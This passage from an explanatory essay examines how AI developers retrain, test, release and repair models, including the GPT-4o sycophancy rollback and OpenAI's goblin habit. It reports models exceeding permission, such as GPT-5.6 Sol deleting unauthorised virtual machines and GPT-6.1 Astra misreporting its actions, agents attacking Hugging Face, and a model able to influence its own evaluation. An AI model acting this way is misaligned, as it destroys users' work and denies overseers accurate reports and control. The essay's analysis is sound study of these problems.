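times as much data as if it had trained once at the end. For four rounds the factor is 2.5, and for Meta's 15 versions it would be 8. Wolf and colleagues also tried to save computation by averaging old reward models or their scores. With small reward models, neither matched the full dataset. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close.

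Recovery depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the initial policy every round was most reliable, because mistakes from the previous round didn't carry over. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. Policies that had overoptimized in the first round did so again in the second, and their average quality stayed at or below zero on the simulated labeler's scale in the third and fourth. By then their responses had also become so uniform that training had little variety to work with, and more accurate rewards couldn't fix the problem.

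As a compromise, the researchers tried starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its result:

*new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × old result*

The formula takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters, with η between 0 and 1 setting the weight. Starting from the combined model led to steady improvement on average and worked better with larger reward models, but it also failed to recover the runs that had overoptimized most.

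Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy in each of their three rounds, saw no loss of quality and halved their training time. The two results are compatible, because Dong and colleagues measured drift from the initial policy throughout, whereas Wolf and colleagues measured it from each round's new starting point and so let it accumulate. Continuing from the latest policy is a reasonable way to save time while that policy is working well. If a developer has just found heavy flattery in its latest version, it is safer to go back to the initial policy and train again on all the labels, including the new ones that penalize flattery.

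The plateau after three rounds is harder to apply to a real product because Wolf and colleagues' simulated labeler never changed its preferences and the instructions came from one fixed collection, so each round left less to learn. Meta's version 14 still raised engagement depth by 11.2%, after users, features and conversations had changed.

### Updating after every 64 choices

Rounds could also be much shorter than Meta's. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, compared several schedules on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 prompts, each of which produced one choice between two responses:

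| Schedule | When the policy changes | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | once, after all the choices | initial policy |
| Periodic | every 25,600 choices, with full retraining | policy from the previous period |
| Online | every 64 choices, by a small adjustment | current policy |
| Online with active selection | every 64 choices, by a small adjustment | current policy, using the most informative pair |

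The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline model's performance after 200,000. Periodic and plain online updating also beat offline training. Because the last schedule also used active selection, its tenfold saving can't be attributed to speed alone.

Active selection works by estimating what the reward model doesn't know. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt. A group of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, each predicts how likely a labeler would be to prefer one response to another. The algorithm then asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most:

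*chosen pair = the pair with the largest variance of P(first response preferred)*

One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since choosing between them would teach the model almost nothing. The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." For the shopkeeper's plan, the method would tend to show the labeler a flattering response and a frank one rather than two equally flattering ones, provided the reward model's prediction of which one people prefer was still uncertain.

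Frequent updating also needed a repair of its own. In earlier online methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The usual remedies were to return to an earlier checkpoint or to train more slowly, and both gave up some performance. Asghari and colleagues instead changed the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response:

*signal = P(response preferred to the alternative) − ½ + ε*

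The small positive number ε raises every signal slightly, and the collapse did not occur when it was included. The speed of the updates was therefore a hazard until the researchers found this correction.

A reward model made all the choices in the experiment in place of people, and it also judged the finished policies. It was built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. If the reward model favored flattery, the algorithm would have learned that preference faster, and the test would have counted this as a success. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving with a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves.

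Simulated labelers also answer immediately. At 64 choices per update, 20,000 choices require about 313 updates, and training must wait for each batch of labels before it can continue. With the turnaround of about 30 minutes in OpenAI's early live system, the waits would total six and a half days, even with labelers available around the clock. With weekly deliveries from a vendor, they would total six years. Offline training needs ten times as many labels, but labelers can work on all of them at the same time. At one minute per comparison, the online method saves about 3,000 hours of labor, but training has to stop hundreds of times to wait for people.

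A developer can keep part of the benefit without pausing training after every few comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes querying people at every step as impractical and presents a method that collects a large batch of possible comparisons, then selects the most informative ones together. Labelers can judge these in parallel, although the reward model's uncertainty estimates are slightly out of date by the time the last label arrives.

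### How many rounds are enough

Researchers have studied the value of frequent updates mathematically in a simpler setting, the dueling bandit problem. A learner repeatedly makes noisy comparisons between two of *K* options. Suppose a company has ten greetings for its assistant and shows users two at a time. The goal is to find the best greeting while showing as few inferior ones as possible. If the best greeting beats another 60% of the time, the other has a gap of 0.1, the excess over 50%. The regret is the average gap of the two options shown, summed over all *T* comparisons.

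Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, asked what happens if the learner may update only *B* times. Their simplest method compares every remaining pair of options in each round and drops any option that has clearly lost to another. It makes more comparisons per pair as the rounds go on, multiplying the number by T^(1/B) each time. The limit on its regret contains the same factor:

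*regret ≤ constant × K² × T^(1/B) × log(T) / smallest gap*

With a million comparisons, the factor T^(1/B) shrinks quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Rounds | T^(1/B) for a million comparisons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 14 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

With about log(*T*) rounds, or 14 here, the guarantee is therefore close to the best known for a learner that updates after every comparison. So few rounds are enough because bad options lose clearly and drop out after a small number of comparisons. Only close rivals need many comparisons, and showing them does little harm because they are nearly as good as the best option. The researchers also proved that no method can avoid the factor T^(1/B), so one or two rounds are too few. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), which they published later that year, presents a method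 with a better guarantee. In experiments on real datasets, this method performed almost as well in about log(*T*) rounds as methods that update after every comparison.

The result counts against the idea that developers should always update faster, but it assumes that the options and people's preferences stay fixed. A language model writes new responses after every update, and the range of things it might say has no end. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem that comes closer to this case. It allows the policy to write any response, but assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as length or warmth. With suitable exploration, the number of rounds then has to grow only in proportion to *d*, apart from logarithmic factors, and the labels needed per round grow as

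*d / (error)²*

A developer could halve the error by collecting four times as many labels in each round, without adding rounds. But real preferences don't reduce to a known list of features, and any list a developer draws up may omit a fault like flattery. The theorem therefore supports larger batches only for preferences that the reward model can represent.

Small batches have another practical disadvantage, because each update depends on the quirks of a few examples. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that fits a language model to users' preferences using 5, 10 or 20 pieces of feedback at a time. With 5, the method improved results on 4 of 13 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. With 20, it improved results on 11 of the 13. The number of updates was the same for every batch size,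 so the larger batches also supplied more feedback in total. Even so, updating on batches of 5 often left results worse than they were at the start.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found no significant benefit from refreshing a different kind of label. They trained models to predict their own behavior, for example whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. To produce the labels, they ran each model on both versions of the prompt before training and recorded what it did. Periodically recomputing the labels from the current checkpoint did not significantly change the results, even though training may change the behavior that the labels describe.

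The researchers had expected this, because their training method adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves most of the model's behavior as it was. The labels recorded facts about a model, not human preferences, so the study can't show that preference data stays fresh. But the result fits the explanation that preference data ages as the policy changes. A policy that has barely changed still produces the kinds of responses that people have already judged, so new labels on them add little.

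Before paying for another full round, a developer can check whether its labels are out of date by having people label a few hundred pairs sampled from the current policy and measuring how often the existing reward model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, the measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is small enough to detect a drop like the one in Meta's reward model, whose accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.2% in 25 days.

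## How a release decision changes the model

Each round of training produces a new checkpoint, and somebody has to decide whether to release it to users. Labels affect the model automatically because they are part of its training data, but a tester's finding affects it only if somebody acts on the finding.

### From candidate to decision

OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o. It explains that to produce a candidate for release, the company tests many small changes to post-training separately, combines them in a single model and evaluates the result. For the April 2025 update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,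 2025). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for that investigation.

The best candidate on one test may not be the best on another. When Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, some did better on tasks related to chemical and biological weapons and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. For its risk assessment, Anthropic used the highest score any snapshot reached, although users would get only one snapshot.

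The candidate then goes through automated tests, mostly fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI has since added a test that is closer to real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the new replies. The results suggested that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the rise acceptable. When it checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

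People could hardly detect a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% by hand. For the rise to be twice its standard error, testers would need about 120,000 replies from each model, and reading all 240,000 at one a minute would take 4,000 hours. People still decide which replies break the rules and how many are acceptable.

OpenAI staff who know the Model Spec, the company's written description of good behavior, also spend a long time talking to each candidate model. These sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", are meant to catch problems that nobody has written a test for, and they depend partly on taste.

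Tests for misuse follow a stricter rule, because a failure can block the release. In 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user could cause. The company also measured deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress. It hires outsiders to attack the safeguards on its most capable models, and much of this work is now automated. Before GPT-5.6's release, OpenAI used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours to search for general-purpose prompts that would defeat the safeguards. The total is a poor measure of the delay, since the same search takes about a month on 1,000 processors and three days on 10,000.

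OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives a promising model to a small number of users and compares them with users of the current version. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired responses, and how people use the product.

For Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on dangerous capabilities, and another team criticized it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy then decided which safeguards the release required. One question was whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The automated tests had become too easy, and the model's scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job.

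### Turning "fail" into a repair

A release decision doesn't change the model's parameters. The developer can release the candidate model, pick another, keep the current version in service or send the candidate back for more work. Picking another candidate changes what users get, but the developer can only choose among models that already exist. If all of them flatter users, picking a different one won't solve the problem.

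A developer that sends a candidate back has to find out what went wrong, which is difficult when an update combines many changes. Suppose an update contains ten changes, and testers find that the updated model flatters users too much. Engineers could train more models, leaving out some of the changes each time, and test each one. If a single change causes the problem, they need at least four pass-fail results to identify it, because three results can distinguish only 2³ = 8 possibilities. If any combination of changes could be the cause, there are about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and they need at least ten results, each from another training run. In practice, engineers avoid most of these runs by reading the bad responses and guessing at the cause, so they need the testers' notes as well as the release decision.

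Developers sometimes find a fault and release the model anyway, leaving the repair to a later model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use on the company's own programming work and found that it went beyond users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 had. In one case during internal use, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI considered such behavior rare enough to release the model. It advised users to supervise long programming tasks and described reducing the behavior as a major focus of research for future models.

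Training can eventually replace a temporary fix. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions not to overwrite users' work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without relying on those instructions.

### Bits in a label and bits in a verdict

Information theory gives a rough way to compare how much a developer can learn from a label and from a verdict. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-fail verdict therefore carries at most one bit, and less when the model is expected to pass. If the chance of passing is 95%, the verdict carries 0.29 bits on average.

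A label on a pair of responses is also an answer to a yes-or-no question, but the labeler may be wrong. If she picks the better response with probability *p*, and either one was equally likely to be better, her label carries at most

*1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

*H*(*p*) measures the uncertainty that her mistakes leave behind. At *p* = 0.8 it is 0.72, so each label carries at most 0.28 bits, and 10,000 independent labels carry at most about 2,800. The result is sensitive to the labelers' accuracy:

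| Human judgment | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One pass-fail verdict | 1 bit |
| A choice among eight candidates | 3 bits |
| 10,000 labels, each right 60% of the time | about 290 bits |
| 10,000 labels, each right 80% of the time | about 2,800 bits |

These figures are illustrative. Real labels aren't independent, since labelers who all like flattery make the same mistake. Labelers also judge nearly the same question in many pairs, so the later answers add little information.

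The comparison also leaves out that a label is about two responses to one prompt, while a verdict is about the whole model and may come after the tester has read hundreds of responses. A developer could have thousands of bits of information about which of two responses is better and still not know how often the finished model flatters users.

The tester's findings also contain much more information than the verdict. If he tries 400 unsound plans and reports how many the model praised, that count has 401 possible values and can carry up to 8.6 bits. If he also writes a 3,000-character page on when the flattery occurs, at about one bit per character, the page holds about as much information as the 10,000 labels. But a training algorithm can use labels directly, whereas somebody has to read the page and turn it into new examples, a changed reward or a new instruction. How little information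 a verdict carries therefore matters most when the developer passes on the result without the reasons.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's launch decision that spring didn't reflect testers' doubts. By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The April update was meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

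OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy. In its view, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the frank response about the shop 1 point above the flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering one 3 points higher. If one new signal receives 15% of the total weight, the frank response still leads by

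*0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40*

If both do, the main signal keeps only 70% of the weight, and the flattering response leads:

*0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20*

Testing each reward signal separately would have missed the problem. The real interaction was probably more complicated, because memory and fresher data are not reward signals. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

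The candidate, called HH inside OpenAI, generally looked good in automated tests before release, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

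The A/B test was very unlikely to expose the fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences and return visits as success, and training had already rewarded the model for responses that earned a thumbs-up. A user who enjoyed hearing that his plan was brilliant would have raised both the training reward and the test results. Meta's live test revealed the failure of version 12 because it measured engagement, which was also Meta's goal. OpenAI wanted its model to be honest as well as liked, but its test measured only whether users liked it.

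Expert testers noticed something wrong, but accounts differ on how clearly they identified it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a stronger warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them the team had found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, the testers had already described the fault, and OpenAI had better information than its own account suggests.

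The people deciding on the launch weighed these impressions against favorable numbers and released the update because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One asked as a joke whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential.

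OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday was convinced something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said free users had the old version back and paying users would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

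In a blog post about OpenAI's article *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. It promised to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes should help OpenAI catch the next flattering candidate earlier, but the model that prompted them still needed a separate repair.

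### The stopgap and the lasting repair

OpenAI could change the prompt and start the rollback before it knew what had caused the flattery. A new instruction only has to describe the unwanted behavior, and a rollback only requires that the earlier version still exists. Both skip the diagnosis and training that take up much of the time between an evaluation and a corrected model.

On Monday, the teams that work on ChatGPT met to look for the cause in how they had trained HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its article dated that Friday, calling its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it was still testing further fixes and revising how it used feedback so that it gave more weight to users' long-term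 satisfaction.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback replaces the whole model, so a developer can't use one to remove the flattery and keep the better mathematics.

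A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived in August:

| Correction | When users got it | Time since the update reached everyone | Problem that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | late Sunday, April 27 | two days | the flattering model was still in use |
| Rollback | Tuesday, April 29, for free users | four days | the March version also flattered |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | 104 days | it missed harmful patterns in long conversations |

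The stopgap therefore took days and the lasting repair about 15 weeks. The 15 weeks are only a rough guide, since GPT-5 was a new model with its own schedule. OpenAI might have finished sooner if it had trained a corrected GPT-4o just for this purpose. GPT-5 didn't settle the matter either, as some users found it cold, and by October Altman was ready to offer friendlier personalities again.

The delay had serious consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Flattery can't explain all of these cases, and some began before the April update. But the restored version remained the default for the months OpenAI spent working on a replacement.

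### How long release testing takes

Developers publish little about how long their own tests last. They run many of them during training, so the release tests have no clear starting point. More is known about outside testers, who receive access on a particular date. The blogger miclchen collected durations from system cards and testers' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes.

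| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 1 week |
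| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks | 8 days |

The testing times listed for 2026 are all about a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. The list covers only models with a published testing time, so it can't show whether testing times are shrinking across the industry.

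Even a long test can leave too little time to fix the model before release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. If those results had revealed a serious fault, OpenAI would have had to trace the cause, train a correction and test again in those six days or postpone the launch. That was enough time to block the model or restrict its use, but probably not to retrain it.

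If the testing period is too short, evaluators may not reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. The model was released on February 5. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and declined to give a formal assessment.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix errors in them, which reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. The developer has to assign staff to support the testers during the extra time and sometimes has to release the model later. Charnock and colleagues also point out that outsiders often see only a model's responses and get little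 information about its training. A tester can then show that a model flatters but will find it hard to identify which part of the training is responsible, so the developer has to do most of the diagnosis.

Outside testing is also optional in many cases. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A developer can also spread testing over a staged release. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period before making the model generally available.

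The developer's own testers are also short of time. While evaluating Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model to debug the testing software, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence its own evaluation. It considered the risk small in this case, partly because its tests had found no sign of such aims. However, some of those results depended on software the model had helped repair. Anthropic also warned that, under tight schedules, its teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

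## What it costs to correct a fault found late

If a developer discovers that its model flatters users, whether a few days before launch or a month after, it can choose among several repairs. The cheapest takes an afternoon and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while the most expensive is to retrain the model from scratch.

### Seven repairs, from cheapest to dearest

Developers don't publish what repairs cost, but it is fairly clear which are more expensive from how much work each one makes them repeat. The times below are rough estimates for a developer that already knows the cause of the fault.

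| Repair | Time | Computation | What to retest | What remains in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | hours | a few more words to process per request | the fault and related behavior | the whole fault |
| Filter outputs | days | one check per response | missed faults and wrongly blocked responses | the whole fault |
| Roll back | about a day | almost none | little, if the old version passed its tests | any faults of the old version |
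| Corrective fine-tuning | days | a very short training run | everything | possibly part of the fault |
| Resume from an earlier checkpoint | days to weeks | the rest of the run | everything | anything learned before that checkpoint |
| Redo post-training | weeks | all of post-training | everything | anything learned in pretraining |
| Redo pretraining | months | the whole of training | everything | nothing, unless the new data has the same fault |

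The weights in the last column are the model's parameters. Changing the prompt, filtering and rolling back are quick repairs because they don't alter the weights.

A filter is a separate program that checks each response and blocks or replaces the bad ones. It works poorly for rare faults. Suppose 500 responses in a million are bad, and the filter blocks 90% of them and 1% of the good ones. It then blocks 450 bad responses and 9,995 good ones, so about 96% of the responses it blocks are good.

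A rollback needs an earlier version without the fault, and the GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 still flattered users.

In corrective fine-tuning, the developer writes or generates perhaps a few thousand examples of the behavior it wants and briefly trains the finished model on them. The developer doesn't have to find where training went wrong, but the repair may not last.

Resuming from an earlier checkpoint does require finding that point. If the fault persists once it has appeared, engineers can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat. With 32 saved checkpoints, they need about five tests. If the fault began after a fraction *f* of the run, the developer pays for the remainder again:

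*cost of resuming = (1 − f) × cost of the run*

The developer must also remove the bad data or reward before it resumes, or the same fault will return.

### The computing bill

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a breakdown of the computing time used to train its V3 model. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2,664,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours. Post-training took 5,000 hours, or about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, post-training cost about $10,000 and pretraining about $5.3 million. These figures cover only the official training run, not earlier experiments.

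At those prices, a developer could repeat post-training many times before the computation became a serious expense. Corrective fine-tuning would cost very little. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while a corrective run on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use five million. At the same GPU time per token, that run would take about one GPU-hour. Engineers could try a hundred variants for a few hundred dollars, so most of the expense would be in preparing the examples and testing the result.

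Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, mainly to improve reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released the open model Olmo 3 in November 2025. It reported that training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about 47 days of pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cluster would have cost $2.75 million. Ai2 then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1.

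| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | about 1,155,000 | $2.3 million |
| Olmo 3, remaining nine days | at most 221,000 | at most $442,000 |
| Olmo 3.1, extra reinforcement learning | about 113,000 | $226,000 |

The extra run alone used about a tenth as much computation as Olmo 3's pretraining. DeepSeek similarly reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. That share is over 50 times the share for V3 a year earlier. In July 2025, xAI had described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as being at pretraining scale.

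If post-training costs 10% as much as a $5.3 million pretraining run, repeating it costs $530,000 instead of $10,000. If post-training costs as much as pretraining, the two most expensive repairs in the list are much closer in price. A saved checkpoint also becomes more valuable as post-training gets more expensive. If a fault had entered Ai2's 21-day run after a week, resuming from a checkpoint saved at that point would have taken 14 days and cost about $150,000, compared with $226,000 for the whole run.

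Retesting can cost more than any of this, because in principle a developer has to repeat all its safety tests after even the smallest corrective run. At DeepSeek's assumed price, the 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards would cost $1.4 million. A developer is unlikely to repeat a search of that size after every small correction, so it has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to the new model. A shorter retest saves money but may miss new damage.

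### Fifty thousand bad comparisons

Labels can also need correcting. According to Lambert's textbook, a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than one cent.

Suppose a developer's guidelines tell labelers to prefer the more encouraging of two responses. The developer meant to discourage rudeness, but the labelers reward flattery, and nobody notices until after 50,000 comparisons.

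| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Price per comparison | $1 to $10 | under $0.01 |
| Price of relabeling all 50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | under $500 |
| Work, at one minute or two seconds each | 833 hours | 28 hours |
| Elapsed time with 100 people or 100 copies of the model | just over one working day each | 17 minutes |

The time for people leaves out the new guidelines and the wait for the vendor.

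Reversing every old label would teach the model to be discouraging, because in many pairs the more encouraging response was also the better one. Throwing the labels away would lose the good ones with the bad. A cheaper method is to have an AI model apply the corrected guideline to all 50,000 pairs and send people only those where its choice differs from the old label. If one pair in five differs, people judge 10,000 pairs for $10,000 to $100,000, plus up to $500 for the screening. This method misses any pair on which the AI model makes the same mistake as the original labelers.

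The cost also depends on when someone notices the fault. If a supervisor spots it in the first 5,000 comparisons, relabeling costs a tenth as much as it would for the full set. If nobody notices until after training, the developer must also pay to retrain the model. The next table uses the lowest human price, the highest AI price and two of the training costs above, and it excludes the cost of retesting.

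| When the developer finds the mistake | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 comparisons | $5,000 | $50 |
| After 50,000, before training | $50,000 | $500 |
| After training that cost $10,000 | $60,000 | $10,500 |
| After training that cost $226,000 | $276,000 | $226,500 |

With human labels, correcting a fault after the cheaper training run costs a fifth more than correcting it before training, because the labels are most of the expense. With AI labels, the same delay multiplies the cost by 21, and waiting until after the more expensive run multiplies it by about 450. AI labels are cheaper to correct at every point in the table. Using them for all 50,000 comparisons saves $49,500 whether the correction comes before or after training, but that is 99% of the human-label cost before training and only 18% after the more expensive run. With either kind of label, checking a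 sample before training can save the cost of a training run, which is nearly the entire cost of a late correction with AI labels.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI found the source of the habit too late to keep it out of the next model. The fault was trivial, but OpenAI documented the sequence of events unusually well.

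OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

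References to the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users complained that the word turned up in almost every conversation. A second investigation found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore

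*(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78*

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with responses to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

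OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it, and described how later training could strengthen it. The developer reuses some of the responses a model produces during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised training. If those examples contain goblins, the model learns the habit again, even without the reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, along with excessive mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a simple filter on animal names would have removed good responses too.

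Once OpenAI knew the cause, it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model, mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although that model never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would have restored a model with the same habit and given up GPT-5.5's other improvements.

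OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The company added an instruction to the prompt that Codex sends to the model. According to Gizmodo, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and forbade talk of goblins and various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The habit is still in the weights, so users who want it back can start Codex without the instruction, using a short command that OpenAI published.

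About four months passed between the first count and the discovery of the cause. Removing one reward is a small change, so most of the delay came from deciding that the problem deserved attention and finding its source. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behavior, which may shorten the next search. Using the prompt to repair a harmless habit was sensible, but it would be a weaker repair for a dangerous habit because anyone who can edit the prompt can undo it.

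### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release a model whose faults it was not willing to cover with a prompt. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user. It also misreported what it had done, and showed more of this deception than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

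The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on a related test, but that evidently did not guarantee a good result for the next version. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended target. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

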